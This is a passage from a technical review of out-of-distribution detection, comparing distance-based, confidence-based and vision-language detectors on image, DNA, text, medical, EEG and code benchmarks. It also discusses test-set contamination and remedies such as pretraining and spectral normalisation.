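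Yahiaoui and colleagues also built the boxes from three convolutional layers in addition to the last embedding. On CIFAR-100, this raised the far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and fine textures, which help to tell a digit from a photograph. Two sets of similar photographs have much the same edges and textures, so for near-OOD images the extra features mostly add noise.

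### Detectors that use words

Vision-language detectors take a different approach. They use CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, which can compare a photograph with any word. The simplest version compares the photograph with the names of the known classes only. An improved one, NegLabel, adds a long list of *negative* words that name none of the classes. If $h$ is the embedding of the photograph, $e_i$ the embedding of the $i$-th class name and $e_j^-$ that of the $j$-th negative word, its score is

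$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} \exp(\cos(h, e_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{i} \exp(\cos(h, e_i)/\tau) + \sum_{j} \exp(\cos(h, e_j^-)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the score favours the best matches. A low score suggests an outside image. Unlike the softmax over known classes, this formula lets some of the probability go to "something else".

How well it works for a fur seal depends on which words are on the list. In a made-up example, $\tau$ is 0.01, a fur seal photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "sea lion" and 0.22 with each of 2,000 unrelated words on the list, and the other class names contribute nothing. The score is 0.60. If the list also contains "fur seal", with a cosine of 0.31, the score drops to 0.23.

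InterNeg, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), chooses the words by comparing them with photographs. It averages the embeddings of 16 training photographs per class and keeps a word only if, for every class, the word is further from that average than the class's own name is. Of the remaining words, it takes the 2,000 with the largest total distance. This rule protects known images from being mistaken for outside ones, but it can also exclude the name of a close lookalike. If "sea lion" has a cosine of 0.30 with the average embedding of the sea lion photographs and "fur seal" has 0.31, the rule excludes "fur seal".

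While in use, InterNeg also computes a matching text embedding for any image whose score is low enough to strongly suggest that the image is out-of-distribution, and adds that embedding to the negative list.

On the OpenOOD near sets, InterNeg reached an AUROC of 82.2%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method of its kind in the comparison and 60.1% for CLIP with class names only. This is a large improvement for a detector whose network never trained on ImageNet labels, but the score only matches the 2023 ResNet-50's 82.16% and is far below InterNeg's own 96.7% on the far sets.

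The adaptation may also help less in practice than on a benchmark. In a test on four other outside collections, better word selection alone lowered the average FPR@95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, while the full method reached 14.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from the outside images in the test itself, and benchmarks contain tens of thousands of them. InterNeg still outperformed the next-best method when Xu and colleagues included only one outside image per thousand known ones, but those outside images were photographs of scenes. Close lookalikes would less often score low enough to trigger the adaptation.

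### NINCO's hardest classes

Averages over a whole test set hide large differences between classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported results for each NINCO class separately, using a ViT-B with the Mahalanobis distance, the best overall combination in their study. Five of the classes it struggled with were:

| NINCO class | Missed | ImageNet class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
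| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

A similar ViT in Müller and Hein's study missed only 31.3% of all NINCO images. Each class has about 92 images on average, so a miss rate near 70% has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance could therefore explain the difference between the quesadilla and the bolognese, but the gap between any of these classes and the average is too large to be chance.

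Most people would struggle to tell the two seals or the two spiders apart, but could tell a donut from a bagel. A ConvNeXt with the same detector rarely did better where the ViT failed badly, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the pairs of classes rather than in one network. Exceptions included the long-tailed silverfish, an insect that the ConvNeXt often missed and the ViT usually caught.

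The fur seals are the best evidence that such misses are avoidable. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, classified 92% of them correctly. The ViT behind the failing detector was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on the thousand classes, so it had already been trained to recognize fur seals. Either the final training weakened the feature that distinguishes them, or the distance gave that feature too little weight. Bitterwolf and colleagues give no comparable figure for the donuts or the other foods.

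The average miss rate can also improve without improving on the hardest classes. On the same ViT, using the largest logit instead of softmax confidence considerably lowered the mean miss rate over NINCO's classes, but mostly because of easier classes. The two scores did about equally well on the hard ones. The Mahalanobis distance, the relative distance and ViM did better than softmax confidence on both hard and easy classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution of results over classes.

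### Images that only seem to be misses

Bitterwolf and colleagues also inspected 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets and counted how many showed a training class, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images showing a training class | Group in OpenOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | Not used for ImageNet |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Near |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | Not used |
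| Textures | 25.6% | Far |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Far |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | Far |

Out-of-distribution sets drawn from ImageNet-21K can include images of training classes because ImageNet-21K's labels sit at different levels of the WordNet tree. For example, SSB-hard contains "rainbow lorikeet", although "lorikeet" is a training class. Checking the tree doesn't catch every overlap. Pictures labelled "police dog" in ImageNet-21K mostly show German shepherds, a training class, but in WordNet neither term is a kind of the other.

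A perfect detector would accept the contaminated images at the same rate as other known images, 95%. On SSB-hard it would then have an apparent miss rate of $0.416 \times 0.95$, or 39.5%, without missing a single outside image. The 44% of Müller and Hein's ConvNeXtV2-L is only slightly higher. If $a$ is the share of contaminated images that a detector accepts, its miss rate on the genuine outside images is

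$$r = \frac{0.44 - 0.416\,a}{0.584}$$

This gives 8% if $a$ is 95%, 18% if it is 80%, and 40% if it is 50%. The second value would match the same network's result on NINCO, but we can't determine $a$ from the SSB-hard score.

The share is probably below 95%, because many of the known objects are small, partly hidden or in the background. The EVA-02 detector's 35% on SSB-hard also suggests a lower share, because a perfect detector's figure is 39.5%. EVA-02 must have rejected many of the contaminated images, unless the sample of 400 overstated the contamination by about 5 points, or two standard errors.

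Contamination also hides differences between detectors. Species, the wildlife collection from which NINCO takes most of its classes, was 57% contaminated. Removing the contaminated images from the sample lowered the ViT's miss rate by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points with softmax confidence. The drop was larger for the Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, because more of its apparent misses were correct decisions.

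NINCO is therefore the more trustworthy of the two near sets, but it has limits. Bitterwolf and colleagues deliberately looked for challenging classes, so its average doesn't estimate how often a classifier would miss unfamiliar objects in practice. Dropping the doubtful images may also have made NINCO somewhat easier than real use, where nobody removes them.

### Are near inputs really harder?

On ImageNet, the comparison between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the outside datasets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them. Near-OOD scores are therefore bound to be lower on average, regardless of why those datasets are hard.

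One of those causes is contamination, which can make a set look near even if the images that are truly outside the training classes are easy to detect. SSB-hard has far more contamination than OpenImage-O or iNaturalist. Textures, which counts as a far set, shows the same effect. Müller and Hein report that length-scaled Mahalanobis distance on ConvNeXtV2-B has a miss rate of 26.5% on Textures, higher than its 22.4% on NINCO. Contamination alone would give a perfect detector an apparent miss rate of 19% or 24% on Textures, depending on whether one first removes the four texture categories that coincide with training classes.

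The CIFAR tests avoid the circularity, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those sets by content. Their AUROCs for a ResNet-18 were:

| Score (2023, ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20% | 89.72% | 58.69% | 69.39% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.80% | 92.20% | 80.15% | 82.92% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 92.96% | 80.18% | 82.40% |
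| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| Energy score | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% |

All three distance scores did worse on the near sets in both tests, so resemblance makes detection harder for them. Most of the gaps are only 2 to 6 points, compared with 9 to 19 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet gaps may be larger partly because the lookalikes are closer, but the sorting and the contamination must also contribute.

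Softmax confidence is an exception. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it did better on near-OOD images (80.27%) than on far-OOD ones (77.76%), as did the energy score. The softmax gap is much larger than the variation between training runs, which was under half a point. It also fits older measurements by Hein and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 network was about as confident about house numbers as about CIFAR-10 photographs. Near-OOD images may be easier to detect here because a related photograph can share features with several of the hundred classes, which splits the probability between them, while an unrelated image can leave the classifier confident.

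The evidence that doesn't depend on how the sets were sorted supports a narrower claim than the ImageNet averages suggest. Near inputs are harder for distance detectors, and very hard when they belong to a class like the fur seal. For scores based on the logits, whether near inputs are harder depends on the known classes and the outside images. A cleaner test on ImageNet would first measure how closely the outside images resemble the known classes, for example with the confusion log probability, and then run the detectors.

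### What a miss rate means in use

Benchmarks usually contain about as many outside images as known ones, or more. In most applications outside inputs are rare, so at the same error rates a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose 1% of a system's 10,000 inputs are near-OOD. Müller and Hein's ConvNeXtV2-B with length-scaled Mahalanobis distance missed 46.9% of the images in SSB-hard, so we assume a miss rate of 47%. The usual threshold rejects 5% of known inputs.

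| | Alarm | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD inputs | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Known inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 548 | 9,452 | 10,000 |

Only 53 of the 548 alarms, or 9.7%, are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from outside, the miss rate is $m$ and the false alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

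Most alarms would still be false with a lower miss rate. At the same network's 22.4% miss rate on NINCO, 78 of 573 alarms would be correct. Even if the detector missed nothing, only 100 of 595 alarms would be correct, because the 495 false alarms would remain. To make half the alarms correct while still catching 53 near-OOD inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%. Raising the threshold would achieve that rate but let more near-OOD inputs through.

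Lowering the threshold to catch nearly every outside image also causes many false alarms. Yahiaoui and colleagues follow the OpenOOD convention, so their FPR@95 is the share of known images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outside ones. For the relative Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, it was 65.04% on the near sets. In the example, the detector would catch 95 outside images and raise about 6,400 false alarms. Contamination makes this figure too pessimistic, since catching 95% of a contaminated set means rejecting many images that actually show known classes.

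Whether 53 catches are worth 495 false alarms depends on the application. If a specialist spends a minute on each rejected image, finding the 53 unfamiliar inputs takes about nine hours. Some of the false alarms may still be useful, because the rejected images will include some known inputs that the classifier mislabels. At its ImageNet accuracy of 87.6%, ConvNeXtV2-B would mislabel about 1,200 of the 9,900 known inputs.

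The 5% false alarm rate also holds only while known inputs look like the images used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test after adding more images of the training classes to the known data, including corrupted images, images in other styles and a newly collected sample. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, and that of softmax confidence dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. Detectors often flagged a blurred or unusually drawn dog as if it were a new animal. If such changes raised the false alarm rate to 15% in the example, the same 53 catches would be among 1,538 alarms.

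## Does the same failure appear in text, genomes, medicine and code?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from photographs, but the calculations behind it apply to any classifier that turns its input into an embedding and the embedding into logits. Fields differ in what makes an out-of-distribution input "near" and in which cause contributes most to the failure.

### Unseen bacteria

Ren and colleagues used a benchmark of short DNA sequences from bacteria. A classifier learns to assign each sequence to a known class, and the out-of-distribution sequences come from classes missing from the training data. These sequences count as near because all DNA consists of the same four letters and related bacteria share many genes.

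The table shows AUROCs for a convolutional network trained from scratch and for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a text, in this case DNA.

| Network and stage | Test accuracy | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 50,000 steps | 82.20% | 66.19% | – | – |
| Convolutional, 500,000 steps | 85.71% | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
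| BERT, no fine-tuning | – | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| BERT, early in fine-tuning | 83.97% | 77.49% | – | – |
| BERT, end of fine-tuning | – | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

As the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 3.5 points, the plain distance lost 13 points and ended close to chance. The relative distance improved over the same training and then levelled off, so longer training didn't simply erase the difference between known and unknown bacteria. The plain distance is the relative distance plus the background distance, which suggests that the background distance caused the drop.

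Overfitting could explain this, though Ren and colleagues did not test that explanation. After training, the network classified 99.96% of its training sequences correctly but only 85.71% of new ones. The detector computes its centroids and covariance from the training sequences. If their embeddings have become more compact than those of new sequences, the detector divides by variances that are too small, and a new sequence from a known bacterium can look as strange as one from an unknown bacterium. The relative distance largely avoids this error because its background Gaussian is fitted to the same training sequences.

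Stopping early is hard to apply as a fix. BERT's early peak of 77.49% was higher than any of its final scores, but finding that peak requires outside sequences, because accuracy on the known data keeps improving. The final scores of about 70% are poor even for the relative distance, so the embeddings of some unknown bacteria may overlap with those of known ones.

### Customer requests and sentence pairs

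CLINC is a collection of short requests to a digital assistant, sorted by what the user wants. It also includes "out of scope" requests, which ask for something none of the known categories covers. These have the same style and length as the known requests, so a detector has to tell them apart by meaning.

Before BERT was fine-tuned, the plain distance had an AUROC of 75.48% and the relative distance had 91.98%. After fine-tuning on the known categories, the plain distance reached 97.92%, the relative distance 97.62% and softmax confidence 96.99%. Dilution fits these results well, because a general language model encodes many features of a sentence that are unrelated to the request.

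Fine-tuning helped the plain distance far less on DNA, so it doesn't solve the problem in general. The CLINC average may also hide hard cases, as NINCO's average hid the fur seals. A request that differs from a known category in one detail is much closer to that category than a request on a new topic is.

Li and colleagues tested confidence rather than distance, using another language model, BART. They trained it on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on known data. The outside inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

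Four scores based on the logits missed 95.0% to 95.7% of the SNLI inputs, no better than chance. They missed 82.6% to 88.4% of the QNLI inputs, slightly better than chance.

These numbers look worse than they are. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so an accepted caption pair can still get the right label. This is a covariate shift, and a classifier that handles captions well should be confident about them. The QNLI result is more worrying because the task is different. QNLI pairs include a question, which another sentence can't imply or contradict in the usual way. Neither result shows whether an embedding distance would have done better.

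### Outside texts that cluster too tightly

Researchers have studied text less than images. According to *AP-OOD* (2026), few detection methods exist specifically for language, and methods from vision are hard to transfer because text is sequential.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found a case where distance ranks texts in the wrong order. Saghir used nine numbers per text to summarise how a small language model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer. Ordinary messages were the known data, and hateful or toxic messages were the outside data. A language model's training data certainly includes toxic text, so "outside" here only means different from the chosen reference messages.

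On one collection of tweets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated toxic messages from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 64.4%. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same nine features, had an AUROC of 44.4%. On conversations with a chatbot, the figures were 65.6% and 45.7%. The features therefore contained a modest amount of information about toxicity, but the distance tended to rank toxic messages as more familiar than ordinary ones.

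To see how this can happen, let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the centre and covariance of the reference messages, and $\nu$ and $C$ those of any group being tested. The group's average squared distance is

$$(\nu-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}C\big)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved, and the second measures how widely the group spreads. Suppose known messages have variance 1 in each of nine directions, so their average squared distance is 9. If the toxic messages' centre is 1 unit away but their variance is only 0.7 in each direction, their average is $1 + 6.3 = 7.3$. The AUROC is then about 39%, even though the toxic group's centre is farther away.

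Saghir found this pattern in the real data and tested it by moving the toxic messages' features away from their common centre until they were as spread out as those of ordinary messages. The AUROC rose from 44.4% to 54.5% on the tweets and from 45.7% to 57.2% on the conversations. Spam messages were already more spread out than ordinary ones, which had been helping detection, and equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 74.2% to 63.6%. A working detector can't use this adjustment because it requires knowing which messages are toxic.

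The reversal also appeared in two later tests whose procedure Saghir had fixed in advance, with an AUROC of 46.7% for toxic comments on news sites and 43.5% for ironic tweets. In ten other evaluations, five results were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. Distance scores therefore do fail this way on some texts, but not typically.

Text length can also make a detector look much better than it is. One score had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam, but only 53.0% when Saghir compared spam with ordinary messages of similar length. Matching for length changed which messages remained in the test, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Still, a high score on raw text may mean only that the out-of-distribution texts are longer or shorter than the others.

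### Rare skin diseases

A rare disease is perhaps the closest medical equivalent of the fur seal. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 26 common skin conditions and tested it on rare ones. Their dataset has 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs, and includes 199 rare conditions, some with a single case. Medical assistants photographed the common and rare conditions with consumer cameras at the same 17 sites, so little besides the disease should differ between them.

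The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 68.1% and softmax confidence 72.1%. Their FPR@95 values were 90.4% and 81.3%.

Guha Roy and colleagues blame poorly fitted Gaussians, because each embedding had 512 numbers and some conditions had only about 80 training cases, too few to estimate a covariance matrix. Their explanation is convincing if each condition had its own matrix, as their count of parameters suggests. If all conditions shared one matrix, there would have been roughly 9,000 cases to estimate it from, which should be enough.

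Softmax confidence also did badly, which poor fitting can't explain. The network labelled only 69.1% of the common conditions correctly, so many known cases must have been ambiguous, and these lower the confidence threshold. The network probably also represents some rare diseases much like common ones.

The photographs did contain more usable information. When Guha Roy and colleagues added 68 rare conditions to the training data as extra classes, the AUROC on other rare conditions rose to 79.4% and the FPR@95 fell to 65.9%. An ensemble of five such networks had an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR@95 of 61.4%.

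*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* also reports that a classifier trained to tell melanomas from benign lesions was about as confident on two kinds of lesion missing from its training data as on melanomas.

### Unfamiliar instruments, tumours and scans

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 detectors on three medical tasks. The table shows AUROCs on their near-OOD sets.

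| Known data | Near-OOD data | Plain distance | Relative distance | Nearest neighbours | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in tumour slides | Other tumours, some from dogs | 63.2% | 52.2% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| Instruments in gallbladder surgery | Other instruments and operations | 76.5% | 67.7% | 55.4% | 50.2% |
| Brain MRI, healthy or Alzheimer's | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | 96.2% | 71.7% | 97.7% | 53.5% |

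The relative distance did worse than the plain one on all three tasks, whereas it did better on DNA. A possible explanation is that these tasks have few classes, which limits how many directions the relative distance can use. The brain classifier has two classes, so the relative distance can use only the direction that separates healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's. A stroke may change the embedding in many other ways, and the subtraction discards those changes.

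The surgical task has a close counterpart to the fur seal example. The classifier labelled unfamiliar robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs as "grasper" with an average confidence of 94.0%, compared with 79.1% for the known images it gave that label. The unfamiliar instruments' embeddings clustered near the grasper class. Scores based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 33.7% on these images, far worse than chance.

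On this task, the plain distance had even more trouble detecting far-OOD images, which showed bowel polyps and eye operations, than near-OOD ones, with an AUROC of 51.5%. However, the classifier has a "no instrument" class, and it gave this label to the polyp images with more confidence than to known images. If no instrument is visible in the polyp images, the label is correct, and counting them as misses is a problem similar to the contamination in the ImageNet test sets.

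Many of the near sets also come from different scanners or hospitals, which makes them easier to detect for reasons unrelated to disease. A Mahalanobis detector that combines all layers had the best near-OOD AUROC on the tumour slides, 91.8%, though it used some outside images to set the layer weights. It separated the known slides almost perfectly from slides of another species' tumour, scanned on another device at another institution. It did much worse on a different human tumour from the same scanner and institution. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it succeeds largely by detecting changes in the image rather than in the cells.

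### Disturbed brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, studied covariate shifts in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained classifiers on two hospital datasets, one labelled normal or abnormal and the other labelled by stage of dementia. They then altered test recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as a wrong filter setting. These changes leave the diagnosis the same, but a wrong setting can still make the classifier fail.

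The table shows the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on the strongest version of each change. For the reference electrodes, it instead shows the range over three alternatives.

| Change to the recording | Normal or abnormal | Dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrodes | 78.6–85.1% | 84.5–92.5% |
| Channels shuffled | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Sampling rate doubled | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| Activity above 15 Hz weakened | 54.1% | 51.9% |
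| Activity below 8 Hz weakened | 28.5% | 15.3% |

The last row shows a strong reversal, which grew as the filter removed more slow activity. Short embeddings are a likely cause, as they probably were for the all-black images. Slow waves usually carry most of the power in an EEG, so weakening them leaves a faint signal. The energy score flags small logits, and its results support this explanation: with the same filter, it reached AUROCs of 68.4% and 79.2%, its best on each dataset. Measuring the lengths of the embeddings would show whether they are the cause.

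Accuracy fell sharply when such shifts went undetected. With the doubled sampling rate, it dropped from 80.5% on ordinary recordings to 67.5% on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered ones. This implies about 54.5% accuracy on the altered recordings, little better than guessing between two labels. Rejecting recordings with low softmax confidence raised accuracy on the mixture only to 69.3%.

A detector built on a separate generative model, trained to produce EEG signals without using the diagnoses, rejected about half of the mixture and restored accuracy to 80.7%. Adding the confidence check raised accuracy to 84.1%. The two scores complement each other here because the generative model's score responds to unfamiliar recordings and the confidence score responds to ambiguous diagnoses. These tests don't show whether the generative model would also flag an unfamiliar disease in a technically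 normal recording.

### New malware and repaired code

In malware classification, a new family is the equivalent of a new species. *MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) trained a system on images made from the files of 25 known families. The system measures a file's distance from each family's centroid in standard deviations, and treats the file as new if it is more than one standard deviation from every centroid. A second network then combines this result with a classifier's prediction. The paper reports an AUROC of 91.1% on new families.

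This is weak evidence that distance works for malware. The abstract states that training requires no outside data, but the training set included some. One table lists 94.0% as the method's false positive rate, while another lists it as the true positive rate, with the same AUROC in both. The AUROCs reported for individual known families range from 0.6% to 99.3%, and the paper doesn't clearly explain what they measure.

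In a more careful study, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) collected 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contains a function with a security flaw and the repaired version of that function, so the two share most of their text. The out-of-distribution functions came from new projects, from flaws disclosed later, or from unfamiliar kinds of repair, but they all still belong to one of the two known classes, vulnerable or patched.

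A simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features had an average AUROC of at most 54.7% on the three outside groups. The best detector reached 73.9% by rescaling the embeddings to have the same variance in every direction, then measuring the distance to the single nearest training function. With 100 neighbours, the best AUROC was only 59.8%. The main problem therefore seems to be a poor Gaussian fit. Code falls into many small clusters, and a function can be familiar because it resembles one training example. The 73.9% is somewhat inflated, because Ievtushenko and colleagues used the outside groups themselves to pick the best layer and number of neighbours.

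Distance from the training data also helped predict mistakes. When the test functions were sorted into ten groups by distance, the accuracy of CodeBERT, a language model for code, fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the furthest. Distance was a weak predictor for individual functions, ranking mistakes above correct answers with an AUROC of only 59.3%. Recently disclosed flaws lay furthest from the training data, but CodeBERT was more accurate on them (57.4%) than on functions from new projects (51.7%).

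Confidence barely fell as accuracy dropped. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger model, accuracy fell from 68.0% on the nearest group to 53.9% on the furthest, while average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. The model was overconfident even on the most familiar code.

CodeBERT wrongly labeled repaired functions as vulnerable more often when their embeddings lay close to vulnerable training code. It mislabeled 58.8% of the closest functions, compared with 9.4% of the least close. This partly follows from how a classifier works, because the embeddings came from an early layer of the same network that assigned the labels.

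The pairs test more directly whether the network distinguishes a flawed function from its repaired version. In new projects, CodeBERT labelled both functions correctly in only 18.9% of pairs, while guessing each label independently would achieve 25%. Combined with its 51.7% accuracy, this means it gave both functions the same label in about two thirds of pairs.

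## Do larger models, different training or outlier examples remove the problem?

CodeBERT gave most flawed functions the same label as their repaired versions, which suggests that its embeddings barely separate the two. A score computed from embeddings cannot recover a difference that they don't contain. Many proposed remedies therefore change the network, either by training it on more data or by changing the loss.

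### More classes, more data, more parameters

Pretraining on a wider set of classes addresses the missing features, because training a network to tell fur seals from sea lions favors encoding the coat. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K to raise the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from about 85%, the best earlier result, to more than 96%. They also found, as Yang and colleagues note, that fine-tuning can weaken the advantage of pretrained features.

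The outside classes in that test were hardly new to the network, since ImageNet-21K contains many cats, dogs and trucks. Bitterwolf and colleagues mention the same objection to tests that use CIFAR-100 as the outside set.

Results from Müller and Hein let us separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. The table shows miss rates on NINCO for two families of networks, with the Mahalanobis distance computed on embeddings scaled to length one. ImageNet accuracy is in brackets.

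| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1K only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2, tiny | 52.3% (83.5%) | 32.8% (85.1%) |
| ConvNeXtV2, base | 44.7% (85.5%) | 22.4% (87.6%) |
| ConvNeXtV2, large | 43.0% (86.1%) | 18.4% (88.2%) |
| DeiT3, small | 53.5% (83.4%) | 50.8% (84.8%) |
| DeiT3, base | 57.2% (85.1%) | 38.8% (86.7%) |
| DeiT3, large | 50.4% (85.8%) | 33.9% (87.7%) |

The tiny pretrained ConvNeXtV2 is less accurate than the large one without pretraining, yet its miss rate on the outside images is 10 points lower. Size also helps more after pretraining. Going from the smallest to the largest DeiT3 lowers the miss rate by 17 points with pretraining and by only 3 without it. Perhaps a larger network learns finer distinctions only if they help predict its training labels.

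The kind of pretraining matters too. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, giving each the detector that suited it best. These are their miss rates on NINCO, averaged over its classes:

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 86.0% | 27.5% |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21K labels, different recipe | 86.7% | 47.7% |
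| ViT-B | CLIP (captions) | 86.6% | 49.1% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then 12,000 ImageNet classes | 87.0% | 39.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million images, noisy student | 86.8% | 55.7% |

More accurate networks generally had lower miss rates when softmax confidence was the score, but that relation disappeared when each network used its best detector. The EfficientNet result is the most informative because the noisy-student method has an ImageNet classifier label the extra images. The network therefore trained on 300 million more photographs without having to learn any distinction beyond the original thousand classes. The two ImageNet-21K rows show that labels aren't the only factor, since the training recipe alone could account for a gap of 20 points.

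At least part of the benefit of pretraining comes from features that carry over to classes the network hasn't seen. Bitterwolf and colleagues separated the NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K from those that don't, and found that pretraining helped with both groups about equally. Overlap between the pretraining and test classes may also help. When Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of softmax confidence against accuracy for 54 networks, they found a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which supplies ImageNet-OOD's classes. They attribute the jump to that overlap. But a detector can still miss a class that the network saw in pretraining, as it did with the fur seals.

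Li and colleagues also tested the effect of scale alone, using twelve networks up to ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 model. Their linear probe's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly with scale and was still over 5% for the largest model. They attribute the remaining error to indistinguishable features, though contamination may account for some of it. Using the outside images to choose directions closed much of the gap between ordinary detectors and the probe. Larger networks therefore encode more of the useful differences, but ordinary detectors still can't identify which ones to use.

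DINOv2's advantage also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its features, and it detected out-of-distribution inputs better than a fully supervised transformer of the same size on both near and far ImageNet sets. In the narrow domains that Yang and colleagues tested, such as tissue slides, the same features did badly at detecting new classes of the same kind of image.

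### Training that preserves distances

Another group of methods targets feature collapse, where a network maps different inputs to the same embedding. Many of them rely on *spectral normalisation*. The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Wv \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing the matrix by this number, and multiplying by a chosen constant, limits how much a layer can stretch its input. That makes the network smooth, which isn't enough to prevent collapse. The protection comes from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most $c < 1$, then

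$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x' \rVert$$

The lower bound holds because the correction can cancel at most a share $c$ of the original difference between two inputs, so different inputs can't end up at the same point.

Three methods build on this idea of controlling sensitivity to the input:

- DUQ, the nearest-centroid classifier of van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses a penalty instead of spectral normalisation. The penalty keeps the gradient of the class scores close to length one at the training images, so the scores are neither too sensitive nor too insensitive to changes in the input.
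- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) replaces the last linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training embeddings.
- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a separate Gaussian to each class, then uses the density to judge whether an input is unfamiliar and the softmax to judge whether its label is ambiguous.

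These bounds still allow a network to embed a fur seal very close to a sea lion. With $c = 0.5$, each residual block can shrink or enlarge a distance by half, so over the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 a distance can shrink to 0.4% of its original size or grow 26-fold. The gap between a fur seal and a sea lion could therefore shrink by a factor of $3^8 = 6{,}561$ relative to the gap between two sea lions without violating the bounds. Real networks also reduce the number of dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers and its ResNet-18 embedding has 512, so any continuous function from the first space to the second must send some different images to the same point.

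Even perfect distance preservation would not reliably separate lookalikes, because the distances it preserves are between pixels. Moving a sea lion a little to the left can change more pixels than replacing it with a fur seal. The large gains that van Amersfoort and colleagues reported were on house numbers, which differ from the training photographs in nearly every respect. Those results support distance preservation as a remedy for far-OOD collapse, but give little reason to expect similar gains on lookalikes.

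The methods also require retraining the network. Müller and Hein write that attempts to add Gaussian mixtures like DDU's to trained networks at ImageNet scale have so far failed.

### Contrastive training and tighter clusters

Instead of preserving distances between inputs, contrastive training arranges the embeddings by class. CIDER, one such method designed for out-of-distribution detection, scales every embedding $z_i$ to length one and gives each class a prototype $\mu_c$ on the same sphere. Its loss combines two terms:

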